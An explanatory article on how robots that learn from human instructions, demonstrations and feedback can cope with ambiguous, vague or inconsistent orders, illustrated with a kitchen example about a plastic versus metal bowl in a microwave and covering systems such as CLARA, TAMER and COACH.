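# How robots that learn from people should handle ambiguous or inconsistent instructions

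## How robots learn from people, and why unclear instructions are a safety problem

In robot learning from people, a branch of robotics, a machine learns its behaviour from what people tell and show it rather than from a program that an engineer writes for each task. The teachers can be ordinary users, who may give spoken orders, guide the robot's arm through a motion, take over the controls when something goes wrong, or mark an attempt as good or bad. Much of this teaching is incomplete and some of it is contradictory, so the robot needs a way to behave well when it cannot tell what a person wants.

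Until recently, this problem arose mostly in laboratories. 1X (2026), a US maker of humanoid robots, announced on 30 April that its Californian factory had begun full-scale production of a home robot called NEO. It planned to ship the first robots to customers that year and said that its first year's capacity, over 10,000 units, had sold out in five days. According to 1X's product page, owners can give NEO chores by voice or by pressing a button. These claims come from the seller, and SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article in the Czech technology press, gives a more modest account, in which the first owners will get a robot that can do only basic chores on its own. At an early press trial, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, and a person in a VR headset was steering every movement.

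### Policies and reward functions

A policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses, and what people have told it, into actions. In mathematical form it is a conditional probability, π(a | o, ℓ): how likely the robot is to make movement *a*, given its observations *o* (camera images, the positions of its joints) and the instruction ℓ. The most direct way to obtain a policy is imitation. Engineers record people carrying out tasks with the robot, then adjust the parameters θ of a neural network until it assigns high probability to the movements that those people made:

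$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)\right]$$

Here the average is over the recorded dataset D. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current model from the company Physical Intelligence that uses this objective with two extensions. The network predicts a short sequence of movements instead of a single one, and it receives other information along with the instruction, such as how well the recorded attempt went.

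A reward function gives outcomes numerical scores that represent what the person wants. For heating soup, it might give 1 for hot soup, 0 for cold soup and −100 for a fire. Users rarely supply such numbers, so the robot has to estimate them from what people say, do and approve of, and then look for a policy that scores well. The difference between this approach and copying people's actions matters when the scene changes. A policy copied from recordings in which someone always reached for the plastic bowl contains no information about why they passed over the metal one. A reward function with a heavy penalty for fire would still lead to the right choice in a kitchen full of foil trays, provided the robot can predict that foil leads to fire. But if the robot estimates the reward function wrongly, there may be no obvious sign of the error, and a capable robot will be effective at pursuing the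 wrong score.

### Four ways to teach a robot

Instructions in words are the easiest for people to give, but they leave out the most information. "Put the bowl in the microwave" doesn't specify how to grip the bowl, how fast to move or, if there are several bowls, which one to use.

Demonstrations supply much of the detail that instructions leave out. A person can guide a robot arm by hand, steer it with a joystick or control it with hand gestures. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared the three methods and found that hand-guiding was generally the easiest and most efficient, especially where parts had to line up precisely, though it requires safe physical access to the robot. Demonstrations from untrained people can also be untidy. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked 40 passers-by in the lobby of a university building to steer a robot arm remotely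 and pour a topping onto ice cream. Their demonstrations followed several different strategies and included steering errors and moves that people made to find out what would work. A robot that copies such a recording cannot reliably tell which parts the person meant it to copy.

Corrections and ratings are forms of feedback, a person's response to what the robot has done, is doing or proposes to do. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) describes an early system that used both. Correcting took more effort than rating because the teacher had to take over and steer, rather than press a button at the right moment. The robot began with 10 demonstrations and then acted by itself, choosing an action 20 times a second while the teacher watched. The system labeled every attempt "good" by default, so a teacher who did nothing in effect approved it.

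Ratings are quick to give but hard to interpret. In an online study by Yu and colleagues, 18 people scored recordings of a robot making tea on a scale from 0 to 100. In one recording the robot dropped the cup at the beginning and carried on with the remaining motions. By the last step the average rating stood at 91, against 95 for a flawless run, apparently because raters were scoring the latest motion and no longer the tea. Another 18 people, who estimated how far the task had got, put the same recording at 23. Both groups answered sensibly; a robot that took the rating for a measure of success would have learned that the cup was optional. (The samples are small, but a gap of that size leaves little room for chance.)

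A further kind of feedback is a choice between options: the robot shows two ways of doing something and the person picks one.

Developers now mix these channels. The training data for π0.7 include demonstrations, interventions (moments when a person took over from the robot) and failed attempts. Human annotators scored the quality of attempts from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches that contained mistakes. When the robot is in use, its operators set the requested quality to 5 and the mistake label to "false". The labels let the network learn from bad examples without imitating them. *MOMO* (2026) is a framework for teaching one robot by pushing its arm, talking to it and changing settings on a screen. Visitors to the 2025 Automatica trade fair tried it and switched between the three methods as needed.

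### From an order to a movement

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides such a robot's software into a perception module, a "brain" that combines what the robot sees with what people tell it, and an action module that drives the motors. Developers connect these parts in two main ways.

In the layered design, a language model breaks the order into steps and passes each one to a separate skill. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), the language model wrote several possible next steps, the system chose one or asked a person to choose, and a low-level module turned the chosen sentence into an arm movement. Google DeepMind's current robots use broadly the same design with much more capable components. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planning model that talks with the user, works out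 the steps, hands the movement to a lower-level model and tracks progress on video while the robot moves. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), a humanoid given a single spoken order walks to a table, picks up a watering can, carries it to a set of shelves and places it in a green bin at the bottom.

The alternative is a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. One such model, π0.7, has about five billion parameters, takes in up to four camera views, and produces 50 movement commands at a time. Most of the robots that Ai and colleagues tested run at 50 commands a second, so each batch covers one second of motion. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a fresh batch, so it gets new movements from the network two or three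 times a second.

The two designs now overlap. DeepMind's lower model is itself a vision-language-action model, and π0.7 can receive its intermediate steps ("open the fridge door") from a second, higher-level network. 1X has announced a third design for NEO, in which one model generates a video of what the robot should do next and another converts the video into movements. The company claims this lets NEO attempt tasks it has no examples of.

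A person can step in at several points along this chain. Before the robot moves, it can ask a question or show its plan, which is easy when the planner works in sentences that anyone can read and reject. Between steps, a person can take the planner's place. Ai and colleagues coached π0.7 by voice, step by step, through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and such sessions can then become training data for the higher-level network. During a movement, someone can stop the robot or take the controls. NEO's owners can book a session in which a 1X employee steers the robot remotely through a chore it does not know, but SMARTmania reports that the employee can connect only at a time the owner has scheduled and after the owner has let them in. These limits protect privacy, but they make the service of little use when an order turns out to be unclear halfway through.

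Telling the robot in words what it did wrong is the most natural form of intervention, but it works poorly with many current models. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tested worded corrections, such as to lower the gripper further before closing it, on failed attempts at four simulated tasks. With publicly available vision-language-action models, the corrections fixed fewer failures than simply trying again. Poor advice does not seem to be the reason, since a manual check of 50 corrections found that 44 identified the cause of the failure and that the robot could have carried out all 50. Even with the enriched models in the same experiments, corrections worked only as well as retrying.

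Ai and colleagues describe a likely mechanism. If the robot always did the same thing in a given scene during training, the network tends to ignore the instruction and repeat the habit. They tested for this by asking the robot to do the opposite of what the training data showed, putting rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish, and report that π0.7 did significantly better than their earlier models. Developers can therefore reduce this habit, though the October results suggest that the models most people can download still have it.

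### The bowl in the microwave

Ren and colleagues use an example to show how easily an order can go wrong. A kitchen robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there are two bowls on the counter, a plastic one that is safe to heat and a metal one that could damage the microwave or even start a fire.

The simplest problem is that the words fit both bowls. An instruction is ambiguous when it fits two or more courses of action in the present scene and the choice between them matters to the person. A robot that always acts on the most likely interpretation will sometimes be right by luck. Ren and colleagues gave ambiguous instructions to a mobile robot in an office kitchen and never let it ask questions. Its planner chose an acceptable plan in 62% of scenarios. They had designed those scenarios to be tricky, and language models have improved enormously since 2023, so the figure is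 a poor guide to today's error rate. But even a better model can't give the robot information about a preference that the person hasn't revealed.

Suppose one member of the family told the robot last week to reheat food in the plastic bowl, and another told it yesterday never to heat food in plastic. Each order is clear and reasonable by itself, but together they are inconsistent instructions, meaning that no single fixed goal, followed without error, would produce both. A robot that treats both as "what the user wants" has no good way to combine them. It might use the plastic bowl half of the time, which would satisfy neither person. Or it might follow the latest order and rule out plastic. Each step is sensible by itself, but the robot would then choose the metal bowl because it is the only one left.

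In the remaining case, the speaker sees no ambiguity. They assume the listener knows that metal does not go in a microwave, so "the bowl" can only mean the plastic one. A current language model has very probably learned this rule from its training text, but the rule still has to reach the network that moves the arm, which may instead repeat movement patterns it learned in training. The robot also has to recognise metal when it sees it, and an enamelled steel bowl can look a lot like a plastic one. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) separates cases in which the robot lacks information about what the person wants from cases in which it has not seen enough, and its robot can move its camera for another look before asking a question. The speaker's assumption is dangerous because a person who sees nothing unclear has no reason to stay and watch.

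All three troubles can sit in the same six words, and from across the room they look identical: the robot picks up a bowl.

### Why the mistake is worse than a chatbot's

When a chatbot misreads a request, it produces the wrong text, and the user can rephrase before anything physical happens. A robot that misreads a request takes the wrong physical action. (Software agents that send messages or delete files fall somewhere in between.) Some of a robot's mistakes are easy to reverse, such as putting a bowl on the wrong shelf, but nobody can reverse a burn or a fire. Asking a needless question about the bowls is therefore a less serious error than using the metal one, because the question takes a few seconds and the metal bowl may ruin the oven.

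Manufacturers can avoid part of the problem by ruling tasks out. NEO cannot pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, its maker's chief executive says in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, and SMARTmania reports that cooking will be blocked entirely at first. The advantage of such blanket limits is that they work even when the robot doesn't understand the instruction. But they also rule out some of the chores people want a robot to do, and a limit on heavy, hot and sharp things would still let it pick up a cold metal bowl.

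A robot may also act before a bystander can correct it. The bystander has to notice the wrong bowl, understand what is about to happen and speak, while a robot controlled by a model like π0.7 executes 50 movement commands per second. The planning layer can't yet reliably catch such mistakes in the bystander's place. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 assigns video frames to the correct fifth of a task's progress 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing if the five levels are equally common. Its estimates of when a key event occurs are off by 0.96 seconds on average. Both results come from Google, which presents them as improvements on its earlier models. The same model can stop a humanoid when a person comes near, which protects the person from the arm but doesn't prevent the robot from putting the wrong bowl in the oven.

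A robot that learns may also repeat the mistake. Suppose it puts the metal bowl in the microwave, and someone takes the bowl out before switching the microwave on but says nothing. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* counts an attempt as good until the teacher presses the button. In a scheme like that, the wrong choice enters the training data as a good example, and the policy becomes more likely to make it again. The mistake could also spread to robots in other homes. According to SMARTmania, each remote session with a 1X employee improves NEO's base model, and 1X says its factory can build 10,000 of the robots a year. How far a single bad example would spread depends on what the company filters out before training. Human annotators, such as those who scored the data for π0.7, catch fumbled grasps and wrong subtasks. But an annotator who sees a robot place a bowl smoothly in a microwave has good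 reason to give it a 5, unless someone has recorded which bowl the household meant.

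## What makes an instruction ambiguous

Whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on the scene. "Pick up the cup" is clear if there is one cup on the counter and ambiguous if there are three different ones. It also depends on what people have said earlier, as Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues point out in *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of kitchen tasks for testing robot planners. If someone has just asked for the ceramic cup, "put the cup on the table" is clear even if several cups are in sight.

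### Spread and cost

A robot can represent its doubt as a probability distribution over goals, P(g | ℓ, s): how likely it is that the person wants *g*, given the instruction ℓ and the scene *s*. With one cup, a single goal gets all the probability. With three cups that fit the words equally well, each gets a third. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_g P(g \mid \ell, s)\,\log_2 P(g \mid \ell, s)$$

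It is 0 bits for one cup and about 1.58 bits for three.

Spread alone is a poor test of ambiguity. If the three cups are clean and identical, the robot can take any of them and nobody will mind. Now suppose someone says "throw out the old mug", and there are two old mugs, one chipped and one faded. The robot is 90% sure that the person means the chipped one. The entropy is only 0.47 bits, but a wrong guess would destroy a mug that the person wanted to keep. The robot therefore also needs a cost, C(a, g), for doing *a* when the person wanted *g*. The expected cost of its best guess is

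$$L^* = \min_a \sum_g P(g \mid \ell, s)\, C(a, g)$$

L* is zero for the identical cups. If we rate losing the wrong mug as 100 on an arbitrary scale, L* for the mugs is 0.1 × 100 = 10. In these terms, an instruction is ambiguous when more than one goal is plausible and L* is large enough for the person to care.

### Other ways for an order to be unclear

Several other problems look like ambiguity but call for a different response.

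| Kind of order | Kitchen example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "Pick up the cup", with three different cups | Ask which one, unless the context settles it |
| Vague | "Put a few potatoes in the pot" | Put in three or four and adjust if the person objects |
| Underspecified | "Cook something nice" | Choose a dish that fits the household's known diets and allergies |
| Indirect request | "I'm thirsty" | Bring a drink |
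| False presupposition | "Bring me the blue mug", when there isn't one | Search, report that it is missing and offer another |
| Infeasible | "Carry the fridge into the hall" | Explain that it can't |

Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, complain that robotics papers use these terms inconsistently. They call an expression ambiguous if it has two or more distinct interpretations and vague if its boundaries are unclear. A clarifying question may not help with vagueness, because someone who says "a few potatoes" probably has no exact number in mind. But a vague word can create an ambiguity, as when two cups could each be "the small cup". *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) sets harmless vagueness aside and adds that the action can be unclear even when the object is clear. "Deal with the cup" might mean set it upright,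 move it or throw it away.

An indirect request leaves the listener to work out what to do. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE, a system for handling such requests. GPT-5, a language model, first infers what sort of object would meet the need. An object detector then proposes candidates from the camera image, and GPT-5 picks one. If nothing suitable is in view, the system chooses a place to search, such as the fridge. A faster component compares new images with stored examples about ten times a second, so the robot doesn't have to run GPT-5 on every frame.

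On two sets of 200 pairs of requests and images, AIDE planned the task correctly 83% of the time with computer-generated scenes and 88% with photographs. The best of eight alternatives scored 49% and 54%. When the object was not detectable in the image, AIDE's success rate fell to about 65%. Three evaluators judged each plan by majority vote, and GPT-5 generated the requests, so there was no real speaker whose wishes a plan could be checked against. The results show that AIDE can find something a thirsty person could drink from, which is easier than finding out what a particular person wants.

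A false presupposition is something untrue that an order takes for granted. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) separates what an order presupposes from what it asks the robot to bring about. "Take the mug next to the kettle" presupposes that the mug is there, whereas "put the mug next to the kettle" doesn't. Robots can miss such errors. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing that the instruction named, and a vision-language-action model still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped the air. *VLN-NF* (2026), a study of agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, found that just adding a "not found" option could cause the opposite error, in which an agent gives up its search too early.

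Whether an order is infeasible depends on the robot. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone saying "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with a coffee machine. A cooking robot should make coffee, a cleaning robot can't help, and a massage robot may need to ask for more information.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) divides cases in which a robot shouldn't simply go ahead into eight categories, but gives abstaining as the correct response to all of them. That is reasonable for a safety test, but too coarse for a robot working in a kitchen. A person who asks for a missing mug wants to know that it is missing, and may be happy with another one.

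### An early system for sorting commands

Park and colleagues built their system, CLARA, to sort commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible. CLARA gives a language model the same command 15 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt and the order in which it lists the objects. If the command is clear, the answers should barely change. If the command is "pick a block" and there are three blocks, the model might choose yellow, then red, then blue. CLARA turns each answer *y* into a vector *e(y)*, using a method that places words with similar uses close together, and averages the distances between all pairs. For an answer with one keyword and N samples, the score is

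$$\sigma = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lVert e(y_i) - e(y_j) \rVert$$

Park and colleagues set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of the scores for clear commands, so CLARA will treat roughly one clear command in five as uncertain. For any command above the cut-off, CLARA uses the language model to check whether this particular robot has the skills to do the task. If it doesn't, CLARA labels the command infeasible. Otherwise, CLARA labels it ambiguous and writes a question for the user.

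The CLARA paper tested its method on about 5,200 commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots. A language model generated most of the commands from handwritten examples, and four people checked them. With the best of three language models, CLARA's score ranked a random unclear command above a random clear one 87.0% of the time, barely more often than the best earlier measure, at 86.7%. But CLARA put 71% of commands in the correct class, compared with 53% for its closest rival, so most of the gain probably came from asking separately about the robot's abilities. In a trial with a real robot that handed objects to people, CLARA classified 16 of 18 commands correctly.

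The language models in these tests are long out of date, but the classification scheme is still in use. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses the same three classes and adds a fourth for unsafe instructions. The main weakness of CLARA's score is that it measures only spread. The distance between two phrases is also a poor guide to how serious it would be to confuse them, since "plastic bowl" and "metal bowl" are similar phrases, but the bowls behave very differently in a microwave.

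Ivanova and colleagues object that many of the commands labelled "ambiguous" are only underspecified. One of CLARA's failures supports this objection. Given "cook something delicious for me", CLARA classified the command as clear and planned to heat some bacon and bread. Park and colleagues count this as an error because they had labelled the command "ambiguous". If a command is ambiguous only when a wrong guess would matter to the person, this is an error only if the person would mind getting bacon and bread.

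### Where the doubt comes from

A robot's doubt can come from the words, the scene, the person's preferences or its own abilities. Bayes' rule separates the words from the preferences:

$$P(g \mid \ell, s) \propto P(\ell \mid g, s)\, P(g \mid s)$$

Here P(ℓ | g, s) is the probability that someone who wanted *g* would use these words. If the person just says "the cup", this probability is about the same for all three cups. P(g | s) is how likely the person was to want *g* before saying anything, so it is higher for the blue cup if they drink from that cup every morning.

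The robot doesn't know the scene directly, only its observations *o*, so it has to average over the scenes that it might be in:

$$P(g \mid \ell, o) = \sum_s P(g \mid \ell, s)\, P(s \mid \ell, o)$$

The instruction is also evidence about the scene, because a person who asks for the blue mug probably owns one. Neither formula includes the robot's abilities. The robot may identify exactly which jar the person wants opened but be unable to predict whether its gripper can turn the lid.

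These distinctions matter because they determine where the robot should look for the missing information. The person can explain their words and preferences, but if a box is hiding the mug, the robot may do better to move its camera, as Liu and Yang's robot does. CLARA does not distinguish between these cases, so when an object is out of view, it treats the command as ambiguous and asks the user. It also relies on a language model to assess what the robot can do. When Park and colleagues specified a cleaning robot whose only actions were "clean" and "wipe", the model classified organising a desk as something the robot could do and generated a new action for it.

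Some problems have more than one source. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a paper on questions people ask robots, attributes false presuppositions both to gaps in knowledge of the scene and to failures in interpreting the speaker.

### What a robot can assume without asking

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people can leave much unsaid because speakers cooperate by following four maxims: give as much information as the listener needs (quantity), be truthful (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). Ivanova and colleagues assume that people will talk to robots in much the same way. On this view, a robot making a salad needn't ask whether to wash the vegetables, because people generally take that for granted, and anyone who prefers them unwashed has to say so.

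The other maxims justify similar assumptions. Truthfulness gives the robot a reason to look for the blue mug before doubting that it exists. Relevance makes "I'm thirsty" a request when someone says it to a robot that can fetch drinks. Clarity suggests that a person who specifies "the metal bowl" doesn't mean just any bowl.

The inference from quantity is the riskiest. It treats a detail the speaker left out as obvious or unimportant, but the speaker may not know that there is a second cup, or may be saving effort. Madureira and Schlangen (2023), in *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, assume that two people working together try to minimise their joint effort. An incomplete instruction is then acceptable if answering a question would take less work than spelling everything out, so the speaker may leave out an important detail and rely on the listener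 to ask. Ivanova and colleagues make some allowance for this where safety is concerned, since an obvious question is then easier to excuse.

### How often people ask

People don't often ask for clarification. *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) puts the rate at 4% of turns in spontaneous conversation and 11% when one person is following another's instructions. These figures come from different studies and aren't directly comparable.

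The lower figure comes from *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, for which Purver, Ginzburg and Healey searched about 150,000 words of British dialogue. Clarification requests made up just under 4% of sentences in everyday talk and just under 3% across all settings. A single annotator labelled the requests. About 35% of them concerned the words themselves, as when someone hasn't heard properly. The higher figure comes from Madureira and Schlangen's 2023 study of a drawing game, where 11.36% of the instruction follower's messages were requests for clarification. As a share of both players' messages, the rate would have been closer to 6%. The number of requests also varied a lot between games, and 59% of games had none.

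People also don't necessarily ask about the things that are ambiguous. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, examined 100 dialogues in which one person told another what to build in Minecraft. They found only one case in which a clarification question came close to addressing an earlier ambiguous reference. The builders usually guessed, and sometimes checked afterwards with "like that?". They asked more about the overall task, such as whether to repeat a pattern on the other side. Language models given the same dialogues tended to ask more about references and less about the task.

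In one Minecraft game, the instructor mentioned "the previous one", and the builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work. The language model instead asked which one the instructor meant. Guessing is reasonable in Minecraft, where a mistake wastes a few blocks, but a robot shouldn't guess when it is about to throw out a mug.

### When the obvious reading is dangerous

Suppose someone tells a robot to "heat the soup in the microwave". The robot is 95% sure that they mean the metal tin of soup on the counter, and 5% sure that they mean the soup in a ceramic bowl in the fridge. The entropy is only 0.29 bits, so a test based on entropy would treat the instruction as almost clear.

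Including cost helps only if the robot counts the right costs. Suppose it assigns a cost of 1 to heating the wrong soup and ignores all other consequences. Heating the tin then has an expected cost of 0.05 and heating the bowl 0.95, so the robot microwaves the tin. If a ruined microwave counts as 100, heating the tin costs at least 100 whatever the person meant, and the bowl is the better choice. C(a, g) therefore has to include all the consequences of the action, not only whether the robot picked the intended object. Even then, the robot shouldn't heat the bowl without saying anything, because it would have the wrong soup 19 times out of 20.

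The robot may also have considered too few options. The person presumably wants hot soup and assumed the robot would take it out of the tin first. Pouring the soup into a microwave-safe bowl would probably give the person what they want without the danger of microwaving the tin. If the robot can't open tins, it has to tell the person.

Derner's system would handle the order differently because it estimates the type of instruction instead of the person's goal. It assigns a penalty of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 to asking about one and 0 to refusing it. For an ambiguous instruction, the penalty is 3 for refusing and 0 for asking. If the system gave this order a 95% chance of being unsafe and a 5% chance of being ambiguous, the average penalty would be 0.15 for refusing and 1.9 for asking, so it would refuse. With these two classes, it would ask only if the chance of ambiguity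 were above 40%. Refusing protects the microwave, but the robot might never find out about the bowl in the fridge.

Derner penalises questions about unsafe instructions because a person who insists may get the robot to comply. Asking for clarification can also make the robot seem willing to carry out the order, according to earlier work cited in Madureira and Schlangen's 2023 paper. "Do you want the tin in the microwave?" has this problem, while "Shall I heat the soup from the fridge instead?" offers only the safe option.

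## What a person's feedback tells the robot

When a robot acts on an unclear order, the person's reaction can be as unclear as the order was. Suppose the robot picks up a plastic bowl of soup and turns towards the microwave, and the person says "no". She may object to the bowl, the microwave or the soup slopping over the rim. She may be judging what the robot has just done, or trying to prevent what she thinks it will do next. Her reaction also depends on how well she expects the robot to perform. Someone who has watched it keep dropping bowls may praise a clumsy grip that would annoy the owner of a better robot. A push on the arm or a thumbs-up is ambiguous in the same ways.

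The timing of feedback is also uncertain. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that people's feedback typically comes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to. In that time, a robot that runs at 50 commands a second will have carried out another 10 to 40 commands. Over a longer task, feedback becomes even harder to link to a particular event. By the last step, the people rating Yu and colleagues' tea-making robot had almost stopped taking the dropped cup into account.

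### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one way to interpret all these reactions. The robot treats whatever the person did as a choice and compares it with what she could have done instead. To do this, the robot needs a list of her options and the robot behaviour each one stands for. For example, a person who presses the off switch could have done nothing instead. Pressing the switch stands for the robot staying where it is for the rest of the task, and doing nothing stands for the robot finishing its plan. Pressing the switch is therefore evidence that staying still is better than the plan.

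People don't always choose well, so the model is probabilistic. If *r(c)* is the reward of the behaviour that option *c* stands for, the person picks *c* with probability

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

β is how reliable the robot assumes the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming only that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best one. A wider margin gives a lower β. The value of β means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

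The robot then updates its belief about the reward function by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r)\,P(r)$$

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop, and the woman sitting beside it pushes the arm away. If she cares about the laptop, pushing scores 1 and not pushing scores 0. If she doesn't care, pushing scores 0 and not pushing scores 0.5, because it saves her the effort. The robot starts with even odds that she cares. With β = 2, the probability of a push is e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 if she cares and 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27 if she doesn't, so the robot's belief that she cares rises to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 0.77. With β = 0.5, the two probabilities are closer, at 0.62 and 0.44, so the belief rises only to 0.59.

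| What she does | Belief that she cares, β = 2 | Belief that she cares, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes once | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Pushes twice | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Doesn't push | 0.14 | 0.40 |

The last row shows that silence is also evidence, but only if she saw the arm and could have reached it. If she was looking at her phone, she had no chance to push the arm, so the belief should stay at 0.5. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* doesn't make this distinction and counts every attempt as good until the teacher objects. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot usually can't observe which options a person considered, and that it can draw a wrong conclusion if it assumes the wrong ones.

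The same reasoning applies to words. A robot told "do not go into the water" could comply by never moving, but someone who wanted it to stay put would have said so. The reasoning also applies to how people leave a room, since shoes lined up by the door suggest that someone wants them that way. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) treats changes to the robot's surroundings as corrections, so the woman could correct the robot by moving her laptop instead of its arm.

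The robot combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each type. It can also learn from which type she chose. If she presses the off switch when she could have nudged the arm, a nudge was probably not enough. Multiplying the probabilities, like the second row of the table, assumes that each reaction depends only on what she wants and not on her earlier reactions. That assumption is doubtful for two pushes in quick succession. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that corrections during an intricate task are connected and that a robot loses crucial information by treating them separately.

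### How people use praise and blame

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested what people do when they can only send a robot good and bad marks. Eighteen people taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Sophie learned by trial and error from the marks, which ran from −1 to 1. Players could click on an object to show that a mark was about that object. The instructions described the marks as feedback and stated that players could not tell Sophie what to do.

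Many players still tried to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 gave positive marks to the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. No correct step ends with an empty bowl on the shelf, so these marks can't have been praise for something Sophie had done. The players apparently meant "pick that up next". Eight players gave fewer than half of their object marks to the object Sophie had last used. Her learning algorithm couldn't represent hints about the future, so it treated the marks as feedback on whatever had just happened.

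On average, 69.8% of players' marks were also positive, and most players favored positive marks even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage her, or may have given up on negative marks because she showed no immediate reaction to them. If people mark to encourage, a positive mark is weak evidence of success, and if they have given up on negative marks, the absence of one is weak evidence of approval.

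People changed their teaching as they went along. The number of marks per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire and give fewer. In interviews, players said they had realised that their feedback was helping. They also used the object marks less when they noticed, correctly, that these had no special effect. All but one player succeeded in teaching the learner to bake the cake, so a learner can succeed with a poor model of its teacher if the teacher is patient and the task is simulated.

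Giving people a dedicated way to offer hints helps. In a follow-up paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the simulated robot to accept guidance and report significant improvements on several measures in a second study. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz, Breazeal and colleagues (2006) describe follow-up work with 200 people and conclude that a robot can learn more efficiently if it interprets positive and negative feedback differently instead of treating them as exact opposites.

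### TAMER and COACH

Even when a mark is about the last action, the person may be judging the action itself or comparing it with how the learner normally behaves. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER assumes the person is judging the action itself. The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement (Knox, Fasel and Stone, *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, 2009). TAMER treats each mark as a sample of a fixed score, H(s, a), for taking action *a* in situation *s*. It learns to predict that score and always takes the action with the highest prediction, without looking further ahead. When the robot acts too fast for a person to mark each action, TAMER divides each mark among the recent actions.

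COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, takes the mark as a comparison. MacGlashan and colleagues model it with the advantage function:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Q is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action *a* and then behaves as usual. V is the total reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The difference, Q − V, is the advantage of *a*, or how much better *a* is than the learner's normal behaviour. Suppose a dangerous route is worth 0, a safe detour 6 and the best route 10. For a learner that always takes the dangerous route, the detour has an advantage of 6 and deserves praise. Once the learner has learned to take the best route, the same detour has an advantage of −4 and deserves a rebuke.

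MacGlashan and colleagues tested which assumption fits real people by recruiting participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They asked them to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50, labelled with scolding and a mild electric shock, and 50, labelled with praise and treats. The dog made three scripted runs. In the first two, depending on the participant's group, it walked through the green squares, took a safe detour or followed the best route. In the third, it took the detour for every group.

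The comparison used feedback on the first step of that third run, which was identical in all three groups. People whose dog had been walking through the green gave it an average of 9.8, those whose dog had been taking the best route gave it −10.8, and those whose dog had been taking the detour all along gave it −18.3. Only the first group differed significantly from the others. The paper doesn't report how many people took part.

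The change of sign is hard to reconcile with a fixed score for each action. But the results don't quite match the advantage function either. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of about zero, yet people punished it. Perhaps they lost patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of feedback, in which case their feedback depended on their own earlier feedback as well as on the dog's behavior.

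COACH turns a mark *f* directly into a change in the policy:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

A positive mark makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and α sets the size of the change. With no mark, nothing changes. People take time to react, so the version for real robots applies each mark to an action from a moment earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the actions before it.

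MacGlashan and colleagues tried both methods on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three and failed on the two that the trainer tried to build up from simpler ones. In one scenario, the trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and later rewarded it only once. The robot drove off because TAMER treated the smaller reward as a new, lower score for staying, which fell below the score for moving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

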